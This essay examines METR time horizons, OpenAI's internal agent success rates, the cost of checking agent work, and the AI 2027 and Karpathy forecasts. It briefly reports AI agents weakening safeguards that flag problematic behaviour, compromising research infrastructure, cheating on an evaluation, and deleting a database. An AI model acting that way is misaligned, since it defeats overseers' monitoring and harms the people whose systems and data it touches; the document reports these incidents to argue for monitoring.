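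Fithian's result also matters for the 99 percent horizon. Where success barely changes with task length, an agent that fails 3 percent of 30-minute tasks would fail nearly 3 percent of three-minute tasks too, so giving it shorter jobs would not make it reliable. Its failures there probably have little to do with length, and its owner would need to find out what causes them.

### Reading a horizon as time alone

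The most common misreading of a time horizon is that it measures how long an agent can act autonomously. METR's page says it does not, but the misreading still appears. When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* referred to "a new autonomy record for frontier models". The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that company bosses have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments, though METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can do.

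A time horizon is measured in the hours a person would need to do the task. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so one that worked four times as fast as a person would finish a 27-hour task in less than seven hours. The horizon measures how hard the task is, not how long an agent can run before someone needs to check it.

The success rate is a bigger problem. An agent working at its 50 percent horizon fails half the time. Its owner must find out which attempts failed, and if checking a 27-hour piece of work takes a person several hours, that is a large part of the cost of the job. A 50 percent success rate may be fine for work that software can check, such as making a program pass its tests. The owner can run the agent several times and keep a version that passes, because checking takes little effort and a failed attempt does no harm.

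A time horizon also doesn't measure harm. METR scores whether the finished work passes, so an agent that fails by simply stopping gets the same score as one that fails after deleting a colleague's files. Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's database in seconds. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still be unsafe to leave alone for even a minute if it has the wrong permissions.

Many jobs are also long only because they repeat. METR says that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could split the problems between them. Similarly, the refund desk might run for months, but each refund is a short task, and a mistake in one does not ruin the next. The owner needs to know how often the agent gets a single refund wrong.

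Suppose a refund takes a person five minutes. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would fail on 0.2 percent of refunds under the constant-hazard formula and 2.1 percent under the falling-hazard formula. Both rates are below 2.5 percent, the point below which a 5-dollar review isn't worth its cost. If a payment also takes five minutes, both rates are far above the 0.01 percent required for the 50,000-dollar payments.

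The owner of a refund desk shouldn't rely on that calculation, though, because METR's tasks are mostly programming, and handling refund requests is a different kind of problem. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of simulated airline cases, three times the higher of the two estimates. The models that reached 27 hours are newer than GPT-5.5 and may do better. Still, the owner would learn more from 119 refunds handled without an error than from any time horizon.

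### Clean tasks

The main complaint about METR's tasks is that they are tidier than real work, a complaint Lee makes about benchmarks in general. Agents do not have to deal with other agents, and limits on their resources are loose. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, by Nathan Witkin, argues that the tasks are unrealistic and points out that no model passed more than 30 percent of the messier half. If those messier tasks are closer to office work, the time horizon for office work is much shorter than the headline figure.

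METR concedes most of this. Its March 2025 paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In a later study, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole, as an employer might, instead of scoring it automatically. METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. At ten times, a 27-hour horizon is 2.7 hours of a specialist's time, and agents would reach 99 percent success on a specialist's eight-hour day another 12 months later.

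METR argues that the trend holds even if the level doesn't transfer. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, with different horizons in each, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. That is reasonable, and it means the 27 hours can't be used as a measure of any particular job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents completed only 46 percent of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Optimists and pessimists can both accept that figure, but it is harder to reconcile with the view that the horizon's level carries over to real work.

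### Thin data

The second complaint is that there are too few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 set, 31 were estimated to take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those, so the estimates for strong models were imprecise. Lee reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over 12, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 from five hours to 66. He quotes David Rein, a METR researcher, calling such measurements "extremely noisy".

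The estimates also depend on which tasks METR uses. When METR moved to the larger set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, though neither model had changed. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the estimate depended heavily on how the testers treated the runs in which they had caught the model cheating.

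In late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much METR's results depend on its estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR treats these times as exact, though they may come from a few people or from a guess, and it ignores the people who gave up. When the reanalysis accounted for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

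METR has responded to the complaint that it chose a convenient curve for the trend. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fits much better than a straight line. METR can't rule out a curve that levels off, but it has seen no slowdown from which to estimate where the levelling would begin. Marcus also suspects that much of the recent gain came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters, rather than the model itself. If he is right, that matters for the foundation question but makes little difference to the supervision question, because a business uses the model and its tools together.

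Noise in the measured horizons affects the date at which agents become reliable less than the choice of curve does. If the true horizon in November was 2.3 times shorter than 27 hours, the eight-hour date comes about four months later, since one doubling makes up most of the difference. Choosing between METR's curve and the Weibull moves the date by about 15 months. METR has concentrated on adding longer tasks, which will reduce the noise. Reducing the uncertainty about the curve would take thousands of runs on short, carefully checked tasks that today's agents nearly always pass.

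## How often agents finish real research work without help

METR's time horizons come from benchmark tasks, but in September and November 2026 OpenAI published estimates of how often coding agents finished real jobs its researchers gave them. What these estimates imply for supervision depends on how OpenAI counted finished jobs, which jobs the researchers handed over, and how long they spent checking the results.

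### How OpenAI counted

OpenAI studied records of ordinary use rather than giving its agents a test. An AI agent acting as an "agentic classifier" judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed. The September study, covering January to July, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

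For the November study, OpenAI updated its method and counted tasks that agents finished without human intervention. Between March and October the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the measured success rate, because outcomes are more often uncertain when work is hard to check, and METR found that agents are better at checkable work. But counting only unaided successes lowers the rate, because a task doesn't count as a success if the agent needs one correction and then does the job perfectly.

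### Which jobs agents finish

Success rates vary widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of unaided success, mostly for August to October. Some come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories may overlap.

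| Kind of work | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers, and serving means delivering those answers to many users at once. Code for this work has to fit into a large existing system and run fast, which may be why agents so often fail at it. How easily software can check the result does not explain the ranking, since engineers can test serving code more easily than they can grade communication. Task length may explain some of the ranking, if monitoring jobs tend to be shorter.

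The rates also cover only work done after someone has decided what to do. In September, OpenAI reported that very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

Success rates for each kind of work are more useful to an owner than the average. A manager who knows only that agents finish 46 percent of medium-length jobs would have to check everything equally, but one who knows the separate rates could spend most of the checking time on serving code. The 79 percent figure doesn't show what kinds of failures occur. An agent that raises a false alarm about a training run wastes a few minutes of someone's time, while one that misses a real fault may waste days of computing.

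### Successes that needed a person

Agents finish many more tasks when someone steers them. OpenAI reported in September that over the previous six months, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35 percent of such tasks alone, they must have finished at least another 35 percent with help, for a total of at least 70 percent.

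A researcher may interrupt an agent that hasn't failed, because the plan has changed or because it is quicker to answer a question than to let the agent work it out. The count may also miss some corrections. TechRadar reports that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and if a researcher finds them a week later, the classifier may already have recorded a success.

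How much help agents get also depends on how closely people watch them. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase since May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). That is nearly 46 hours of agent work a day, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours could give each hour of it about ten minutes of attention. More than a tenth of researchers had at least 16 agents running at once. Some agents may therefore finish without help because nobody had time to step in, which would raise the unaided success rate in cases where they didn't need the help.

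### Naam's 16 minutes

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that these figures undermine forecasts based on METR's chart. He estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80 percent of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam estimates the horizon that benchmarks imply using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models from the research group Epoch AI. Among the models METR has tested, five more points on the index correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. His estimate is nearly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and just over six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure.

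Like Lee, Naam criticises benchmarks for favouring clearly defined tasks over messy ones. His figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI is already generous, because he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

The published rates support Naam's figure for OpenAI. On a scale where each doubling counts equally, the midpoints of the two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour bands are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Drawing METR's curve through the October rates at those points puts 80 percent success at 16 minutes, and the falling-hazard curve that Ord prefers puts it at 10. The exact match with Naam's figure is partly luck, because this calculation makes no allowance for bad requests. If one request in ten were impossible for anyone, METR's curve would give 26 minutes. Bad requests at that rate change the answer by less than a factor of two, so they can't account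 for a 33-fold gap.

### How large the gap is

The benchmark figure is less certain. Naam infers a horizon of nearly nine hours from an index. METR's latest measurement, 27 hours at 50 percent success, implies about 8.7 hours at 80 percent if the hazard rate is constant, but only 4.1 hours if it falls. With the lower figure, the benchmark horizon is about 15 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI, instead of 33 times.

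METR and OpenAI may also time people differently. METR measures how long a skilled newcomer takes, and someone who knows the project could be up to ten times as fast. OpenAI describes its estimate only as the time "a human" would take. If that human is a researcher who knows the code, a task OpenAI rates at 16 minutes could take up to 160 minutes by METR's measure. At 160 minutes, the gap would shrink to between 1.5-fold and 3.3-fold.

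That is the most favourable case for the benchmarks, since ten is the top of the range. If insiders are three times as fast as newcomers, the gap is five-fold to 11-fold. Naam considers the same objection and replies that his gaps are "not a mere ten-fold", which is true of his figures but not of every reasonable alternative.

The two measures also differ in what counts as help. METR's agents receive full instructions at the start, but researchers at work often make a short request and expect to refine it. Each refinement may count as an intervention in OpenAI's figures. Those figures therefore understate what agents could do with complete instructions, but they fairly measure how often agents can handle the instructions people actually give.

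### Whether the gap is growing

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's benchmark rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic but argues that agents are improving more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. He finds that between June and October, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than it would have on METR's trend.

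In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the political commentator Richard Hanania sides with Naam against a critic who cites METR's chart, ECI and other measures as evidence that AI will transform the world very soon. The critic's strongest point is that several measures show the same exponential growth, but measures that all rely on tasks with checkable answers could overstate progress in the same way.

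The published rates allow a partial test. The table repeats the earlier calculation for March and October, using both curves.

| Success rate and curve | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 50%, falling hazard | 35 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes | 3.8 times |
| 80%, METR's curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
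| 80%, falling hazard | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.1 times |

For comparison, OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of ECI. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, that is a 3.8-fold increase over seven months. So at 50 percent success, real work has roughly kept up with the benchmarks or fallen somewhat behind. At 80 percent success, the comparison depends almost entirely on which curve is used. METR's curve shows hardly any growth in real work, which supports Naam, while the falling-hazard curve shows real work growing only a little more slowly than the benchmarks.

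If growth continued at these rates, agents would complete eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time in about two years on the falling-hazard curve and in more than seven on METR's. Both curves extend well beyond the data, because the calculation uses no task shorter than two hours. The slow growth Naam finds in OpenAI's month-by-month results from June to October supports the longer estimate, though that is a short period.

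The hopeful calculation from METR's trend assumed that the horizons for 50, 80 and 99 percent success all grow at the same speed. If Naam is right about OpenAI, the 80 percent horizon is growing more slowly than the 50 percent one, and reliability will improve more slowly than capability.

### What researchers choose to hand over

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. At success rates of 79 percent on monitoring jobs and 25 percent on serving-code jobs, agents given equal numbers of each would finish 52 percent overall. If researchers learned which jobs suit agents and made four in five of the jobs they delegate monitoring jobs, the overall rate would rise to 68 percent without any improvement in the model.

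The success rate can also understate how much agents have improved, because researchers who find that agents can manage easy jobs may start giving them hard ones. If four in five jobs were serving code, for example, the same agents would finish only 36 percent.

There is good evidence that people are giving agents bigger jobs. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. The Next Web, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for tasks of eight or more hours increased nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Active users grew fivefold over the same period, so much of that increase may come from new users rather than from existing users delegating long tasks more often.

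Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this problem. A shift towards eight-hour jobs cannot lower the rate for three-hour ones, but two jobs of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Researchers also differ in skill with agents. Fortune (2026) describes a few people at OpenAI who seem comfortable running many agents, while most use them "more sparingly and hesitantly". As the hesitant majority delegates more, its results will count for more in the average.

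Separating these effects would take an experiment, such as giving the March and October models the same sample of real requests. Without one, the doubling from 23 to 46 percent shows that delegation at OpenAI works better than it did, but not how much of the improvement came from the models.

### Where agents work alone now

Agents at OpenAI come closest to working unsupervised when they monitor training runs and answer technical questions. Several teams there have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen this year and that one team has stopped holding the sessions. A wrong answer to a technical question usually does little harm, because the researcher tries the suggested fix and sees whether it works.

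Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Infobae reports that none of the tasks Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Anthropic's figure is a share of all the work, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's, which is the success rate on jobs that researchers chose to delegate.

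In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude sought approval only for deployment, the one step that is hard to undo, as Shavit and colleagues recommend for such steps. Experienced users of Claude Code also still supervise its work, but they choose when to step in.

Success rates don't measure how agents behave while working, unless the classifier looks at more than the result. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). In July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it uses to train models after agents compromised its research infrastructure. Even jobs that agents nearly always finish therefore need some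 automatic monitoring.

### When checking takes up the gain

The review formula compares checking an agent's work with leaving it unchecked. Researchers face another choice as well, between delegating a job and doing it themselves. Let *H* be the time a person would need for the job, *p* the agent's chance of finishing it unaided, and *c* the time it takes to check the result. If the person redoes every failed job, delegating costs an average of *c* + (1 − *p*) × *H*, while doing the job by hand costs *H*. Delegating saves time when

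*c* < *p* × *H*.

The share of the job spent on checking must therefore be smaller than the agent's success rate. For a three-hour job, the 46 percent success rate allows up to 83 minutes of checking, twice as much as in March. A three-hour monitoring job would allow more than two hours of checking. If the job is serving code, 45 minutes of checking uses up the whole gain, and reading unfamiliar code that has to run quickly and correctly can easily take that long.

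Delegating short tasks to agents saves less time than their high success rates suggest. With 80 percent success on a 16-minute task, delegating saves time only if checking takes less than 13 minutes. On a six-hour task with 35 percent success, checking can take up to two hours and six minutes. This may be why researchers hand over long jobs that agents usually fail. A success saves most of a day, and a failure takes up only the time needed to recognise it.

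The calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, which is too harsh, because a researcher can often repair one with less effort than starting again. It also assumes, too generously, that the checker catches every mistake. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. A manuscript can be corrected after release, but the damage is much harder to undo when an unnoticed error gets into the training of a new model.

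Most of OpenAI's researchers seem to think the trade is worth it. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer using a model from 2024, according to Infobae. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months. These are hypothetical choices by people whose employer sells the product. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost 2,400 dollars a day in October, up from 1,500 in September.

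The same researchers complain of "AI slop", work that looks complete but needs close review before anyone builds on it. Slop takes longer to check but doesn't necessarily lower the success rate, because code can pass its tests and still be hard to read or extend. The researchers also said that agents lack judgement about which experiments are worth running. A person can't check that judgement without thinking the problem through again, so *c* approaches *H*, and delegating saves almost nothing even if the agent is usually right.

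## Two forecasts from 2025: AI 2027 and Karpathy's decade

OpenAI's researchers hand over more work to agents each month but still have to correct much of it. Two forecasts from 2025 differ on how long that stage will last. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April, AI systems take over the coding at a leading AI company in 2027. In October, Karpathy said that working agents were about a decade away. The forecasters agree that the agents of 2025 needed people to watch them, and they expect better agents to be built on language models. Their forecasts are about eight years apart because they differ on what counts as a working agent, how often it must succeed, and how fast progress will be.

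### The coder in AI 2027

The date in the scenario is based on *Timelines Forecast*, a separate forecast by two members of the team, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025). It estimates when a company will have a *superhuman coder*, a system that can do any coding task in AI research that the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for each human engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget. The system doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

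Most of the forecasters expected such a coder later than the year in the title. Taking everything into account, Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030, so each thought the coder was as likely to come before that year as after it. But 2027 was among the most likely single years in all their models. A forecast's median can fall later than its most likely year when it has a long tail, and Lifland's ran past 2050. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario, asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* whether the team really thought things would move so fast, and answered "Sort of no".

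Lifland and Jurkovic required 80 percent success on coding projects that take a person about a month, but called the 80 percent threshold highly uncertain. They reasoned that a system with skills as evenly spread as a human engineer's might need slightly less than 50 percent, while the uneven systems of 2025 might need more than 90. They chose 80 partly because METR published data for that threshold.

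A coder that fails on one project in five can still transform a company that has people to catch the failures. But its 80 percent success rate is far below the 99.9 percent or more that the Princeton group wants for high-stakes work without supervision. The forecast therefore gives a date for a very productive coder, not for one that nobody needs to check.

### Allowing for messy work

Lifland and Jurkovic's preferred method allowed for agents doing better on benchmarks than on real work. They started with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR scores automatically, and extrapolated the best scores to predict that an agent would beat about 95 percent of human attempts in 2026. They expected agents at that point to need "substantial supervision" on real eight-hour tasks, though some would finish jobs lasting hours with little help. OpenAI's figures for October, when agents finished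 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, fit that description well.

They then listed the gaps that would remain between such an agent and a superhuman coder, and estimated how many months each would take to close at 2024's pace of progress. Professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch made their own estimates for the same gaps.

| Gap to close | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
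|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions, 80% success | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

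The total is a rough guide, because medians don't add up exactly and the authors expected AI to speed up its own development. Still, it shows where the forecasters disagreed. FutureSearch expected agents to reach month-long projects sooner than Lifland or Jurkovic did, but thought everything after that would take far longer. Its overall median for the superhuman coder was 2033.

OpenAI's records now allow a check on the middle rows of the table, from large codebases to company-specific work. These rows cover roughly the difference between a tidy benchmark and real work, and they add up to 12 months for Lifland, 8 for Jurkovic and 34 for FutureSearch. If METR and OpenAI time people in the same way, the gap between benchmark horizons and real work at OpenAI is between 15-fold and 33-fold. Closing it would take 18 to 23 months at the 4.5 months per doubling that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed.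 So Lifland and Jurkovic were too optimistic about messy work, and FutureSearch seems to have been too pessimistic by about as much.

*Comments on AI 2027*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, questions the method because people who list the gaps between a benchmark and a job tend to discover more gaps once the first ones close. The forecasters made an allowance for this in the last row of the table, but nobody can know how large it should be. Someone replying on the same page agrees that this happens but adds that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, by FutureSearch's forecasters, makes the related point that even a simple-sounding project requires someone to choose an approach, divide the work among a team of agents and put the pieces back together.

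### Nineteen months of revisions

The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, and have changed the milestone twice. An *Automated Coder* is an AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. A *superhuman AI researcher* is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

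| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2030 (Lifland) |
| May 2025 | Superhuman coder | Lifland's two models move 15 and 18 months later |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives even odds before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the authors expect it in 2027 |

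Most of the delay in May 2025 came from treating diminishing returns more carefully, after outside criticism. In December 2025 the team disclosed a bug that had exaggerated how much early AI help would speed up research and made the model's median about nine months too early.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put it at 70 to 90 percent. The group is grading its own forecast, and it dropped some old predictions from the later count. It also records misses, such as a Chinese national drive for AI that hasn't happened.

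The forecast gradually relied less on how often a coder must succeed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the 80 percent horizon required for the milestone from three years to one. In August the group gave time horizons less weight, because it could not say which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. It came to prefer *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and an Automated Coder's at 20, and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. Going from an excess of 1 to an excess of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

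The forecast date is sensitive to today's uplift, which nobody knows well. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold speedup in an April survey, which brings the date forward to autumn 2027. A METR study found a speedup of as little as 1.04 times, which pushes the date to 2030, though METR believes its method understated the effect. Uplift is useful for judging reliability because it already subtracts the time engineers lose to checking and repairs. But it doesn't show whether agents can work unsupervised, since an engineer can work twenty times as fast and still review every change.

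The November revision came after METR studied Anthropic from inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as their historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution explained most of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4 percent.

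A single report moved them a long way, and there are reasons to be cautious about it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half, and warns that people who argue about timelines are often talking about different milestones.

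The revised forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down, although its authors would like that to happen. They think companies are "not on track to align" such a researcher, meaning to make its goals match what its developers intend. Their forecast of 2027 is for when AI will be able to do the research, and they think it would be dangerous to let it do so unsupervised.

### Karpathy's employee

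Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "the decade of agents" would be more accurate than the slogan "year of agents". He already used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex every day and called such early agents "extremely impressive".

Karpathy said an agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire", and his test was when you would prefer the agent to the person. He said agents failed this test because they were not intelligent enough, could not handle enough kinds of input besides text, and could not operate a computer as an office worker does. They also lacked continual learning, so "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it".

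Karpathy's intern has a much wider job than the superhuman coder, which does one kind of work and doesn't need to remember a colleague's instructions from last month. But Karpathy's standard is lower on speed, since an intern doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as anyone.

When Patel asked why ten years and not one or fifty, Karpathy offered no model. He said that he had watched predictions in the field for about 15 years, that he thought the problems were "tractable" but difficult, and that on average "it just feels like a decade to me". Unlike the *AI 2027* forecast, his can't be checked step by step, but it also doesn't depend on a model that could have bugs. The *AI 2027* team says its forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement too.

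In the same interview, Karpathy said he expected what he calls an autonomy slider in the meantime. In a call centre, for example, AI might take 80 percent of the calls and pass 20 percent to people, each supervising about five AI systems. Call-centre work suits this because it is repetitive, happens entirely on a computer and needs little background, and the same is true of the refund desk. His decade forecast therefore allows for some agents to work without constant supervision before 2035.

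### The march of nines

Much of Karpathy's caution comes from Tesla, where he led work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo gave him a flawless drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was nearly ready. He now considers demonstrations poor evidence of readiness. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine of reliability, and in his experience "every single nine is the same amount of work". He recalled that Tesla's software gained two or three nines in about five years.

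Five years for two or three nines is 20 to 30 months per nine. At that rate, an agent that succeeded 90 percent of the time in 2025 would need three to five years to reach 99.9 percent, so the rest of Karpathy's decade has to come from the missing abilities. His rate is also not far from the 12 to 20 months per nine that METR's trend implied, if the horizons at every success rate grow together.

He applied the rule only where failure can do serious harm. That includes production code, where one mistake can expose millions of people's personal records, but not vibe coding for fun. Patel strengthened the comparison by adding that a human driver has an accident about every seven years, while an agent that writes code nonstop would get through seven years' worth of work much sooner.

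Patel also pressed Karpathy on how office software differs from cars. He argued that much of the decade in self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply, so moving an agent into a new field is like taking a finished driverless car to a new city. Karpathy doubted that the models supplied that much, because they still had many gaps. Patel then pointed out that copying a program costs almost nothing, while someone has to build each robotaxi. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world".

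That concession affects how fast agents spread more than how reliable they are. Patel's point about common sense bears on how long the march itself takes. Since October 2025, agents have spread through programming much faster than driverless cars spread through cities. But driverless cars had only one job to master, while general software work involves thousands, a difference Karpathy recognised when he called software the harder problem in some ways.

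### From "not yet an employee" to "does not work"

The press shortened this to a simpler claim. Coacci (2025), *As workers fear for AI job cuts*, ran in Fortune under a headline saying that agents would "take a decade before they even work". Karpathy did say that agents "just don't work", but he was explaining why Patel would not replace his staff with them. The headline leaves out this comparison with employees, though the article includes it. The next day Fortune ran Roytburg (2025), *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, which focused on a question for investors, although Karpathy had told Patel that he was not sure companies were overbuilding. Near the end, Roytburg did report Karpathy's view that the problems were surmountable.

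Karpathy had tried to prevent this. He told Patel that he was "only sounding pessimistic" because he was reacting to exaggerated claims online, many of them made to raise money or attract attention. In a post after the interview, he described his timelines as five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is advancing. His own estimate was ten years, which implies that the party guests expected success in one or two.

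Willison immediately recognized that the disagreement depended on the definition of "agent". He agreed that agents able to replace a person and learn on the job were not arriving in 2025, but said that coding agents that run tools in a loop already existed. His definition, a system that runs tools in a loop, is the useful one for an owner deciding whether to let an agent write code on a separate copy of a database.

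### Objections, and what Karpathy said next

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, his response to the interview, Mowshowitz wrote that a decade seemed like "an eternity" for agents. It seemed less long to him if Karpathy meant general intelligence, and he suspected that an agent would have to come close to that to meet Karpathy's standard. He also thought that agents in 2025 lacked context and particular skills, such as using a computer, more than they lacked intelligence, and that focused effort could quickly supply the missing context and skills.

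Mowshowitz objected mainly to the pace Karpathy expects. Karpathy predicts many small improvements in data, hardware and algorithms, with no single one dominating, much as in the past. Mowshowitz found it "rather crazy" to expect the next ten years of AI to resemble the last ten when investment is far larger and AI already helps to build AI. METR's report on Anthropic is evidence for his view, subject to the reservations about that report.

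Karpathy soon changed how he worked. He wrote about 80 percent of his code by hand in November 2025 but left about 80 percent to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He thought the best agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that month. By February he was calling programming "unrecognizable". The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example of an agent that built a video-analysis dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

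The Decoder presents this as a dramatic reversal, three months after Karpathy had called agents "useless". He did change his mind about coding agents as tools, which he had found unhelpful on his own unusual project in the autumn. His view of whether agents could work like employees had changed much less. He advised anyone with code that matters to "watch them like a hawk", because agents make wrong assumptions, build on them without checking and don't ask when they are confused. They might also write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In February he still listed direction, judgement and oversight among the things people must supply.

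### OpenAI's research intern and Todd's scoring

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal. Under the second, people would still supervise the automated researcher.

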